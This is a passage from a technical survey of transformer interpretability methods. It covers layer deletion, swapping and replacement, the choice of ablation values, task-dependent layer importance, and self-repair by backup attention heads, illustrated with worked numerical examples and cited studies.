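The choice of measure can even reverse the trend with depth. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compared a model's vectors for the same word in two sentences, such as "bear" in "the grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear". In GPT-2 small, the average cosine distance between the two vectors was 0.07 in early layers, 0.22 in the middle and 0.17 in late layers. The KL divergence between the logit lens predictions from the same vectors kept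 rising, from 2.1 to 10.7 to 16.5. The model therefore seems to distinguish the two uses best in the middle layers if judged by distance, but in the late layers if judged by predictions. Not all of these differences concern meaning, because in some sentence pairs the words that settle the meaning come after the ambiguous word, and the model cannot use them yet. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the probes of Lad and colleagues, whose accuracy on word meaning also fell after mid-depth, since the information may have changed form instead of disappearing.

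Reading information from a late layer does not show that the model uses it, either. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models an image and asked for a one-word answer on whether it contained a certain object. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered the colours, materials and number of the other objects almost perfectly, though the question was not about them. Much of this information remained even in the tuned lens's logits for just "yes" and "no", recorded at every layer.

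An answer became available no later than the first layer where it can be decoded. If the logit lens shows "Paris" at layer 12, later layers were not needed to bring it into the output format. If a tuned lens or a probe shows "Paris" there, the activation contains enough information to predict it, though perhaps only information from which later layers could compute the answer. Failing to decode the answer at a layer doesn't show that it became available later, because it may be present in a form that the decoder cannot read.

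None of these dates identifies the operation a layer performs. In the rotation example, finding out what layer 6 does requires changing its input. Inserting (0, −3) just before layer 6 while the model answers a question about France changes the output to "Rome". Inserting (0, 0) makes the model favour neither capital, even though the question still names France. Layer 6 therefore passes on whatever value it receives and does not look up the capital itself.

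## Deleting, swapping and replacing layers

Changing one value in a layer's input, as in the rotation example, works only if the experimenter already suspects what the layer does. In many studies, experimenters start without a hypothesis. They delete a whole layer, swap it with another or overwrite it with a copy of another, then measure how much the output changes.

### Three tests of a layer

Deleting layer n removes aₙ and mₙ from the sum, so layer n + 1 receives hₙ₋₁ instead of hₙ. This measures the layer's marginal contribution, the difference it makes when all the other layers are present. Swapping two layers changes their order but still runs both, so it tests whether the order matters. Replacing one layer with a copy of another runs the copied layer twice and the overwritten layer not at all, so it tests whether the copied layer can substitute for the overwritten one.

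Suppose the stream is a single number that starts at 2 and passes through two layers:

| The two layers | Intact | First one deleted | Interchanged | First one replaced by the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double the stream | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Add 1, then add 3 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| Add 1, then double | 6 | 4 | 5 | 8 |

If two layers each double their input, either can replace the other, but the model still needs both. A layer that adds 1 and a layer that adds 3 can be swapped, but neither can replace the other. Of deleting, swapping and replacing, only replacing compares what two layers do. It can still mislead, because two layers that have little effect on the output can replace each other even if they do different things.

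### What takes a component's place

Deleting a layer amounts to zero ablation of everything it writes. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, divides a component's output on a text x into an average μ over some set of texts and a deviation from it:

a(x) = μ + δ(x)

Zero ablation removes both terms, mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resample ablation replaces it with the deviation from another text.

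Suppose a component outputs 11 if a sentence's subject is singular and 9 if it is plural, and a later component picks the verb form by checking whether this value is above 10. Mean ablation inserts 10, a value that no sentence produces. Resample ablation inserts 9 or 11, which is sometimes the wrong value for the sentence. Zero ablation makes the later component treat every subject as plural, and it can also activate components that are normally inactive. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, 5 − x) outputs 0 when x is 9 or 11, but 5 when x is 0.

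*The Hydra Effect* (2023) calls resample ablation probably the most principled choice, because every inserted value occurs naturally. But a natural value can still contradict the rest of the stream, for example by marking the subject as singular when the stream also contains a plural noun. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) use the term "spoofing" for damage from such false or inconsistent information, and distinguish it from the loss of information that the component supplied.

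One way to reduce spoofing is to replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage. This was tested on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, with prompts in which the model has to name the person who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 18% as much as a resampled value and 33% as much as the mean. None of these replacements carries information about the prompt, so the additional damage must come from the inserted values. For the median component, most of the damage measured by the usual ablations therefore came from the inserted value rather than the loss of the component's information.

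*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common interventions produced activations outside the model's natural distribution. Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers do not respond to them. Others activate dormant pathways, and the output may then confirm the experimenter's hypothesis for the wrong reason. The paper did not test layer deletion, but the concern also applies to it, since every later layer was trained on streams that included the deleted layer's output.

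Mean and resample ablation stay closer to natural activations, but they preserve whatever is constant across the chosen texts, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. In the invented model that completes "The capital of France is", the head in layer 10 adds a marker for "capital city". If every text in the experiment asks for a capital, the head's average output still contains the marker, so mean ablation would change little and the head would appear to do nothing.

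The choice of replacement value can matter even more when an experimenter replaces most of the model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of how to read and write transformers directly, reports a test that keeps a small set of components and replaces the rest. The model kept its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros, but in only 3% when they were resampled values. The figure for zeros was higher partly because zeros also removed components that work against the prediction.

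### Which layers can trade places

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compares interchange and replacement in pretrained language models. Let P be the intact model's distribution over next tokens, Pᵢ←ⱼ the distribution after a copy of layer j overwrites layer i, and Pᵢ↔ⱼ the distribution after the two trade places. The distances are averages over a set of prompts:

d_replace(i, j) = max( E[D(P ‖ Pᵢ←ⱼ)], E[D(P ‖ Pⱼ←ᵢ)] )

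d_interchange(i, j) = E[D(P ‖ Pᵢ↔ⱼ)]

Replacement can go in two directions, and the formula takes the more damaging one.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and Garcia measured the replacement distance for all 276 pairs of them on 100 prompts. The distance was below 0.10 for 98 pairs and below 0.05 for 18. Nine of the ten closest pairs lay within layers 4 to 8, counting from zero, and a looser group of similar layers extended from layer 3 to layer 12. The first two layers were 2.60 apart. Interchange gave similar results in this model.

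Some of the published figures contradict each other. The paper puts every pair that includes the last layer above 2.0, but it also states that the first two layers are the only adjacent pair above 0.10. For layers 4 and 5, it gives 0.036 for the worse direction and 0.001 for the average of both directions, but the average of two non-negative numbers must be at least half the larger one, which here is 0.018. The findings that the middle layers are interchangeable and the first layer is distinctive fit what Lad and colleagues found, but the exact distances and the status of the last layer are uncertain.

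Garcia suggests that the middle layers repeat roughly the same refinement. Another possibility is that each of them matters little for ordinary text. Deleting layer 5 raised the model's perplexity by 5.1%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so the loss rose by ln 1.051, or 0.05. That is close to the distance of 0.036 between layers 4 and 5. The two figures come from different texts and measure different things, but they suggest that a copy of the neighbouring layer may be little better than no layer. Averaging the weights of the two layers raised perplexity by 677%, so if they perform the same operation, they do it with different weights.

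The damage also depends on which other layers remain. Deleting layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which adds up to 17.0%. Deleting all three together raised it by 22.3%.

In Qwen3-8B, the two tests gave different results. Among 102 pairs of layers at most three apart, 18 had an interchange distance below 0.10, but none had a replacement distance that low. Layers 25 and 26, for instance, were 0.056 apart by interchange and 0.334 by replacement. Like the layers that add 1 and 3, they can be swapped with little effect, but neither can replace the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, both distances were small for most neighbouring layers.

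Garcia then used each distance to choose layers to delete. The table shows how much perplexity rose after the deletion of three layers.

| Basis for the choice | Qwen3-8B, layers | Qwen3-8B, rise | Llama-3.1-8B, layers | Llama-3.1-8B, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 15, 17, 20 | 10.2% | 24, 25, 26 | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 28, 31, 32 | 48.1% | 9, 10, 11 | 39.1% |
| Random | 10, 20, 25 | 17.2% | 14, 19, 22 | 40.4% |

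In Qwen3-8B, selecting layers with the replacement test gave worse results than selecting them at random. The advantage of selecting by interchange depends partly on also taking all three layers from one region. When the layers were spread out, perplexity rose by 15.3%, not much less than with random selection.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the two tests tied only in how much damage their deletions did. They chose entirely different layers, and neither did noticeably better than chance. With five deletions, both did better than chance, at about 85% against 142% for chance, but they still had no layer in common. Which layers of this model appear redundant therefore depends on the test used.

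### Small changes that matter

Comparing a layer's input with its output is much cheaper than deleting layers and retesting the model. A common score is

1 − cos(hₙ₋₁, hₙ)

averaged over many tokens, and researchers often take a low score as a sign that the layer matters little. Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that this can fail completely. For any set of distinct labelled inputs, they construct a transformer that classifies all of them correctly, but gets every one wrong after losing the layer with the lowest score. That score can be as close to zero as one likes.

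The construction works because later layers amplify a small change, while other layers make large changes that do not affect the output. For example, if the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 1), that layer's score is only 0.005. But if a later layer multiplies the second number by 100, that number can still determine the answer.

A proof that such a model exists does not show that trained models resemble it, so Hinostroza and colleagues deleted each of the 28 middle layers of a Pythia, a Mistral and an OLMo model and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. The correlation between this change and the score was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, where −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Layer 16 of OLMo had a very low score, but deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average. These correlations exclude the first and last two layers, whose importance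 is easy to detect, so they probably understate how well the score works on a whole model.

Comparing two layers' activations isn't a reliable way to choose which layers to delete either. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, deleted pairs of neighbouring layers from Amber-7B. Perplexity rose from 11.0 to 55.7 when they deleted the pair with the most similar activations, but only to 26.9 when they deleted the least similar pair.

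### What layers compute only together

Kim and Lim mainly study how far one layer's computation depends on another's. For two layers, they start from the same stream h and run both layers, only the first, only the second, and neither. They then combine the results by inclusion-exclusion:

U(h) = F₁₂(h) − F₁(h) − F₂(h) + h

Suppose h = 1, the first layer's update is h, and the second layer's update is h². The first layer alone gives 1 + 1 = 2, and so does the second. Together they give 2 + 2² = 6, so

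U = 6 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 3

The final 1 compensates for subtracting the input twice. The result, 3, is how much the first layer changed the second layer's update, from 1 to 4. If the second layer always added the same number, U would be 0.

Two layers can trade places without being almost independent in this sense, although Garcia argues otherwise. Swapping the two doubling layers has no effect, but from a stream of 2 they give U = 8 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. Swapping two layers measures only how much their joint effect depends on their order. The tolerance of middle layers for swaps is therefore evidence against a strict order between neighbours, but it does not show that they work independently.

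For a larger set of layers T, the sum runs over every subset S, with alternating signs:

U_T(h) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |S|) F_S(h)

This leaves only what appears when all the layers in T run and isn't accounted for by any smaller group of them. Six layers require 2⁶ = 64 runs. To compare different stages of training, Kim and Lim divide the length of U by the length of the last layer's update, which gives 3/4 in the example. This ratio can exceed 1, so it is not a share of the update.

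They calculated this measure for groups of two to six consecutive layers in seven Pythia, OLMo and Amber models. It grew during pretraining in all 35 combinations of model and group size. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. In Pythia-1.4B, it began to grow only after about 2 billion training tokens. During that model's training, the average gap between Garcia's two distances grew from 0.03 to 0.40, so its layers increasingly tolerated reordering better than replacement.

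To test whether the output depends on this joint computation, Kim and Lim subtracted U from the stream just after the last layer of a group. For a pair, this leaves the stream as if the two layers had run in parallel on the same input. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. Subtracting U did more damage than the control in all 35 combinations. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied perplexity by 809, compared with 2.0 for the random vector. In Amber-7B, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05. The size of the effect is erratic. In Pythia-6.9B, the factor falls to 63 for groups of four and rises to 1,472 for groups of five.

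A random vector is a weak control here. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, it probably points mostly in directions that later layers hardly use. A vector that a layer writes is less likely to do so. A better control would subtract a part of the last layer's ordinary update that has the same length. Without that control, the experiment shows that the joint computation affects the output, but not that it matters more than what the layers contribute separately.

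### Importance depends on the task

Perplexity on ordinary text may not reveal a layer's importance for a particular task. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) deleted one layer at a time from Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B by setting its weights to zero. A few layers stood out on two sets of mathematics problems, mainly layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama, and deleting one of them typically reduced accuracy by 60% to 80%. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, no layer stood out, and the largest drops were 10% to 30%. The same layers stood out on mathematics in versions of the models that had gone through instruction tuning, distillation or reinforcement learning.

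The critical layers are at a relative depth of about 0.8 in Qwen and between 0.5 and 0.6 in Llama, so finding them in one model would not have shown where they are in the other. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that the layers whose deletion caused the sharpest drops in performance varied between models and tasks. Deleting a single layer could severely impair mathematics and programming but had little effect on summaries of news articles.

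Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning requires specialised layers, whereas factual recall does not. But a solution to a mathematics problem is much longer than the answer to a trivia question, which magnifies small differences between layers. Suppose deleting layer A causes a fatal error at 1% of tokens, while deleting its neighbour, layer B, causes one at 0.1%. A 200-token solution then has a 13% chance of avoiding a fatal error without layer A and an 82% chance without layer B. For a three-token answer, the chances are 97% and 99.7%. Layer A would look critical for mathematics and ordinary for trivia even if it had nothing to do with reasoning. Qwen's text remained largely fluent without layer 23, which rules out a general collapse but not occasional errors.

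The way researchers score answers can have a similar effect. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) deleted layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and tested the models on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. When they compared the probabilities of the possible answers, most of the damage came from deleting the earliest layers. When the models had to write their answers, deleting middle and late layers also did substantial damage. The questions were the same, so the knowledge needed to answer them cannot explain the difference.

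Some deletions improve results on one task and worsen them on another, so length and scoring do not explain every difference between tasks. Hinostroza and colleagues found that deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on a mathematics dataset and lowered it by about 6% on a programming dataset. According to *TELL-TALE* (2025), a study of task-specific pruning, deleting layer 3 of a Llama model improves its results on a harder version of GSM8K, while deleting early layers brings accuracy on common-sense questions close to zero.

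### From damage to function

If deleting a layer has little effect, that shows only that the model can do without the layer on the tested texts, by the chosen measure. The layer may still matter, because averages can hide rare but important effects. Suppose a layer matters for only one token in 200, and deleting it raises the loss on that token by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.025 and perplexity by 2.5%. That equals the smallest rise Garcia reports for deleting one layer of Qwen3-8B, so a layer with this effect would be among the first removed. The tested task may also not need the layer, or other components may compensate for its loss.

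A large drop in performance does not identify a specific role either. Song and colleagues removed attention heads one at a time from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, and removing certain heads lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems by about 60 percentage points. They call these "reasoning heads". Layer 35 is the last layer, so its heads can affect later steps of a solution only through the token the model writes. The heads might be needed to write numbers correctly or to end an answer in the right place. To support the label, removing the same heads would have to leave performance on other tasks of similar length mostly intact.

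Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, made this kind of comparison for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models. For each task, they used two automated methods to find a circuit, a set of heads and MLPs that appear to be responsible for the behaviour. For most tasks, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the same number of random components of the same types. But with circuits found by one method, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. These differences may be small partly because accuracy cannot fall below zero, which hides any difference between two removals that both bring it close to zero.

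The circuits also overlapped heavily. In Llama-3.2-3B, one method found 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, in the circuits of all six tasks. Removing such a component could ruin addition because everything the model does depends on it. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points, but few of those neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next.

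*Beyond receptive fields* (2026), a study of networks that label each item in a sequence, found that removing a component can cause damage by closing a path that other information was using, as well as by stopping the component's own operation. In networks whose normalisation opened such a path, the damage from removing a component after training differed roughly tenfold from the damage from training without it.

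Addition was the main exception in Li and Subramani's experiments. When they removed the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, accuracy fell by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. This is good evidence that these components matter more for addition than for the other tasks, but they could be adding digits, carrying them or copying the numbers to where the model adds them.

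## Backup components and self-repair

Suppose two components each add 1 to a total, and the model caps that total at 1:

y = min(1, a + b)

Suppose two components can back each other up, and the output y is 1 when both are present. Removing either one leaves y at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. An experimenter who ablated one component at a time would conclude that neither does anything, although together they produce the whole output. Inclusion-exclusion subtracts the two individual effects from the effect of removing both, which gives 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 and so assigns the entire effect to the pair.

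In this example, neither component changes when the other is removed. In language models, later components often change when an earlier one is ablated, in ways that partly preserve the original behaviour. Researchers call this self-repair. A backup component has little effect in the intact model but becomes important when another component is removed. The best-studied backups belong to a circuit that completes sentences by supplying a name.

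### Name-mover heads and their backups

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small completes a sentence that mentions Mary and John and then continues "John gave a drink to". They call the task indirect object identification, because the right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences.

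"Interpretability in the Wild" traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which together exclude the name that occurs twice and output the other one. In a sentence that mentions Mary once and John twice, some heads at the second "John" attend to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat. At the last position, other heads read this signal and change the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy it to the output.

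The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 of layer 9, both counted from zero. To test whether these heads copy names, Wang and colleagues passed the vectors of many names through each head's W_OV matrix and then through the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to "Mary" but lower its logit, so heads 10.0 and 10.7 have opposite effects even though they are in the same layer.

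When the researchers removed the name movers, other heads that normally contribute little began to copy the right name. The researchers called these backup name movers. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the eight known backups compensate. On its prompts, the right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57 on average. The table shows how much replacing the outputs of various heads with zeros reduced this margin.

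| Heads removed | Sum of the separate effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads at once did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. About half the margin remained, so the eleven heads are not the whole mechanism.

The three name movers normally contribute far more to the margin than is lost when they are removed. A component's direct effect is what its own output adds to the margin through the unembedding. For the name movers this was 2.52, almost the entire margin. After their removal, the direct effect of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, and that of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39. The heads outside the backup group supplied slightly more of the compensation (1.17) than the backups (1.11).

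### Early accounts of self-repair

*The Hydra Effect* found similar behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, on 1,209 factual prompts. It compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect, the change in the output from ablating that layer. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also deprives later layers of its output.

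In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer, while attention in other layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical creature that grew new heads when someone cut one off. The late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top token in the intact model, also lowered it less after the ablation.

The paper illustrates the two processes with an output y = x + f, where x normally has the value u. In the repair case, f is 0 while x is intact and becomes u when x is ablated, so y is always u. In the erasure case, f is always −x, so y is always 0. Ablating x leaves the output unchanged in both cases, but in the erasure case nothing replaces x, because its contribution never reached the output.

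At middle layers, the two processes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. When the ablated layer came early, later attention layers did much of the compensating, but when it was layer 23, almost all of the response came from the MLPs. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly silences parts of a network. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout but still compensated, so dropout isn't necessary for the effect.

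Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary text from the Pile. They define self-repair as the part of the change in the right token's logit that the head's own direct effect does not explain:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head loses its entire direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In several model families, many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a helpful head raised the logit.

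In some of these models, self-repair occurred even for heads in the last layer. Pythia models run the attention part and the MLP of a layer in parallel, so nothing comes after the last attention heads except the final layer normalisation. This divides the stream by a number proportional to its length. If S is that number in the intact run and S′ the number after the ablation, then

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE

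A head that helps to predict the right token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it tends to shorten the stream and make S/S′ greater than 1. If the ratio is 1.02, the logit is 15 and the head's direct effect is 0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is −1.02 × 0.5 = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling makes up for more than half of the loss without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured.

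They also found the erasing process in individual neurons. A small number of late MLP neurons oppose what an earlier head writes and weaken when that head is ablated, but the neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. They concluded that self-repair is "unlikely to have a single clear mechanistic explanation". One of their more speculative suggestions is that self-repair follows from gradual refinement. On this view, a layer that improves whatever prediction it receives would also correct a stream that an ablation has made worse, even though training did not prepare it for ablations.

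### Finding a component that seems to do nothing

Gong and colleagues developed a way to search for backups once an experimenter knows which primary components to remove. It compares the effect of ablating a candidate head in the intact model with the effect of ablating it after the primary heads are gone. Let z be the intact model's logits, and let subscripts name the removed heads. For a candidate u and a primary set S,

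δ(u) = z − z_u

δ(u | S) = z_S − z_(S and u)

score(u) = E[δ(u | S)] − E[δ(u)]

Here E measures the size of a change in the logits as the variance of that change across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by the intact model's probability for it, averaged over the prompts. For small changes, half of this variance approximates the KL divergence. The score is high for a backup, because its effect grows, and zero for a head that has an equally large effect in both conditions, however important it is.

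They also proved that some backups are invisible in the intact model. Their proof uses an output of the form

y = q + (1 − q) · b

where q is 1 while the primary component works and 0 after its removal, and b is a backup that always outputs 1. A further component, n, also outputs 1 but feeds into nothing. While q is 1, ablating b changes nothing, and neither does ablating n. Small changes to either have no effect, and their activations are identical. Any score based on a component's activation, its gradient or the effect of ablating it alone must therefore rate b and n the same. Once q is 0, y depends entirely on b.

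An experimenter could learn things from the intact model that the proof doesn't cover. In GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues could also find the backups without ablating anything, by ranking heads according to how strongly they attend to the right name from the last position. But this works only if the experimenter already knows that the backups copy a name.

Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, where 0.5 is chance. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard estimate of importance in the intact model, which uses gradients, scored 0.665, and single ablation scored 0.603. Ranking heads only by their effect after the name movers were removed scored 0.758, so most of the improvement comes from comparing the two conditions. Two more specialised rankings from the intact model did about as well as conditional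 co-ablation. Ranking heads by their attention to the right name scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output varies with that of the name movers' outputs scored 0.93. The intact model therefore contained enough information to find these backups, although the standard importance measures did not capture it. Conditional co-ablation's ranking is good but imprecise, with only four of the eight backups in its top eight heads and six in its top twenty.

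Matched controls show that the method does not merely detect heads that matter more in any damaged model. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in average depth, damage to the margin and overall change to the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary heads, the probability fell to about 0.40. The method also does more than favour late heads. All eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, which narrows the search but does not identify them. When the candidates came only from those three layers, conditional co-ablation still reached 0.909, compared with 0.691 for single ablation.

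The eight labels came from experiments that removed the name movers, which could favour a method that does the same. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second set of five likely backups, using attention patterns, weights and direct effects in the intact model. Their method scored 0.983 at recovering these, and single ablation scored 0.444.

The evidence from other circuits is weaker. The score agreed with how much each head compensated in eleven of twelve tests with four sets of primary heads, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method has been clearly shown to find the name-mover backups in GPT-2 small, but there is only modest evidence that it finds backups in general.

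### Repair as released opposition

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablation were opposing the removed signal all along, and that the ablation only releases this opposition. They reject the idea that these components switch on after the ablation.

They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, and measured how strongly each model favoured the right verdict over the wrong one. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for more than half of this margin. They call these the core. Instead of deleting the core, they varied how much of its signal was present. Let a be a core neuron's activation on one statement and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the paired statement. They set the neuron to

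a(λ) = m + λ(a − m)

At a dose of λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 its value no longer depends on whether the statement is true or false, and at −1 it has the value for the opposite statement. The ablation values compared in the previous section correspond to different doses, and the dose can vary between prompts. When Ahmad and colleagues applied the same scale to GPT-2 small, mean ablation of head 9.6 had a median dose near 0, but the dose was outside −1 to 1 for 40% of prompt pairs.

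At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron, or another single direction that a head or MLP writes along, contributed to the right verdict. They did this by replacing its value with the one from the paired statement and recording the drop in the margin. Within the range from −1 to 1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

They call a direction with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero: 52 counterweights and 16 relays. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers selected directions that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity.

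One counterweight is a neuron in the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B. For true statements, its own term is −1.78 and its γ is −1.16, so it lowers the margin by 2.94 in the intact model and by 1.78 at a dose of 0. Judged only by the difference, the neuron would be credited with 1.16 of self-repair, although it pushes the model away from the correct verdict in both conditions.

The straight line is a good approximation but not an exact law. Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. However, joining neighbouring measurements predicted these points considerably better, and a parabola did better still. The researchers acknowledge that the test shows a smooth, nearly linear response but does not favour a straight line over other curves of that kind.

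They also compared the direction in which the core neurons write with the weights through which each later direction reads the stream. Closer matches tended to come with steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before any ablation. It is weaker evidence of opposition, because the comparison predicts the size of the slope but not its sign.

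### Dormant backups or standing opposition?

Counting counterweights cannot show which of the two accounts is correct, because any component whose contribution rises as the core's signal falls has a negative slope, whether it opposes the answer or already supports it. For example, backup head 10.6 has a direct effect of 0.07 in the intact model and 0.21 after the removal of the name movers. This increase would give it a negative slope, even though the head never opposed the right name.

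How the backups' effect changes as the signal weakens is more informative. A component that switches on only when the signal is nearly gone would show no change at first and then a jump. Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured how much the backups mattered at each. Removing a backup lowered the margin by 0.047 with the name movers intact, then by 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The increase is almost exactly linear, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. This is evidence against a sudden switch but not against dormant backups in general, because in the formula from the proof, y = q + (1 − q) · b, the effect of removing b also grows linearly as q falls, starting from zero.

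The remaining difference is what a component does in the intact model. A component in standing opposition contributes negatively there, while a perfectly dormant one contributes nothing. The eight backups as a group fit neither description, since they already add 0.57 to the margin. The other 133 heads fit opposition better, because their total begins at −0.77 and they include the two negative name movers. The whole rise in their total could come from lost opposition, if some of these heads contribute 0.39 throughout and the others together go from −1.16 to zero.

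Ahmad and colleagues also tested GPT-2 small, using heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the circuit followed the linear law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7, a negative name mover, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Head 10.6 had a slope of −0.01, not reliably different from zero, even though its direct effect triples when the name movers are removed. The two studies' results may differ because zeroing a name mover removes everything it writes, whereas changing the dose removes only what distinguishes one name from the other. Head 10.6 may respond to the rest of the name mover's output, such as a signal that some name is about to appear.

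Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the two kinds of component more directly in Pythia models on the same task. They removed the output of the heads that copy the right name, but only from the input of selected later heads. Heads that suppress the copied name then suppressed it less. Backup heads, which had contributed more after a full ablation, changed little or contributed slightly less. The suppressing heads therefore read the copied name directly, as a counterweight would, while the backups seem to respond to changes elsewhere in the computation.

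An indirect response can still be linear, so this experiment does not contradict the dose law. In GPT-2 small, the response of head 11.10 was curved, but it became nearly straight when Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, which carries much of the core's influence on head 11.10. Still, the experiment counts against describing all self-repair as released opposition. The evidence better fits a mixture in which some components oppose the signal and weaken with it, others support the answer and strengthen, and both respond gradually.

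### Less repair in larger models

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether self-repair depends on model size. They used six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, which had trained on the same data in the same order. In each, they removed or weakened the name-copying heads until these had lost a direct effect of about 0.8 logits. They then divided the response of the rest of the network into parts that add up exactly:

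loss of margin = direct effect removed − reduced suppression − added by other heads − added by MLPs and normalisation

The table gives their measurements on 2,000 new prompts, in logits. A negative loss means that the margin grew.

| Parameters | Direct effect removed | Reduced suppression | Other heads | MLPs and normalisation | Loss of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
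| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.04 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models compensated for the entire loss, and the three larger ones for less than half. Compensation seems to drop abruptly between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters rather than decline steadily, although with one training run per size, the exact location of the drop may be accidental. The smaller models reached nearly the same result in different ways. In the smallest, compensation came mainly from reduced suppression, while in the 1-billion-parameter model most of it came from a single head.

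One reason for the decline is that larger models have less suppression to release. In the intact 410-million-parameter model, the suppressing heads lowered the margin by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. Gupta and colleagues suggest that smaller models first overshoot and then correct the excess. In the logit lens, the margin between the two names peaked at an intermediate layer in the four smaller models and at the end in the two largest. There was no overshoot when the right name was compared with the average of all other tokens instead of the other name. By that measure, its lead was greatest at the end in every model.

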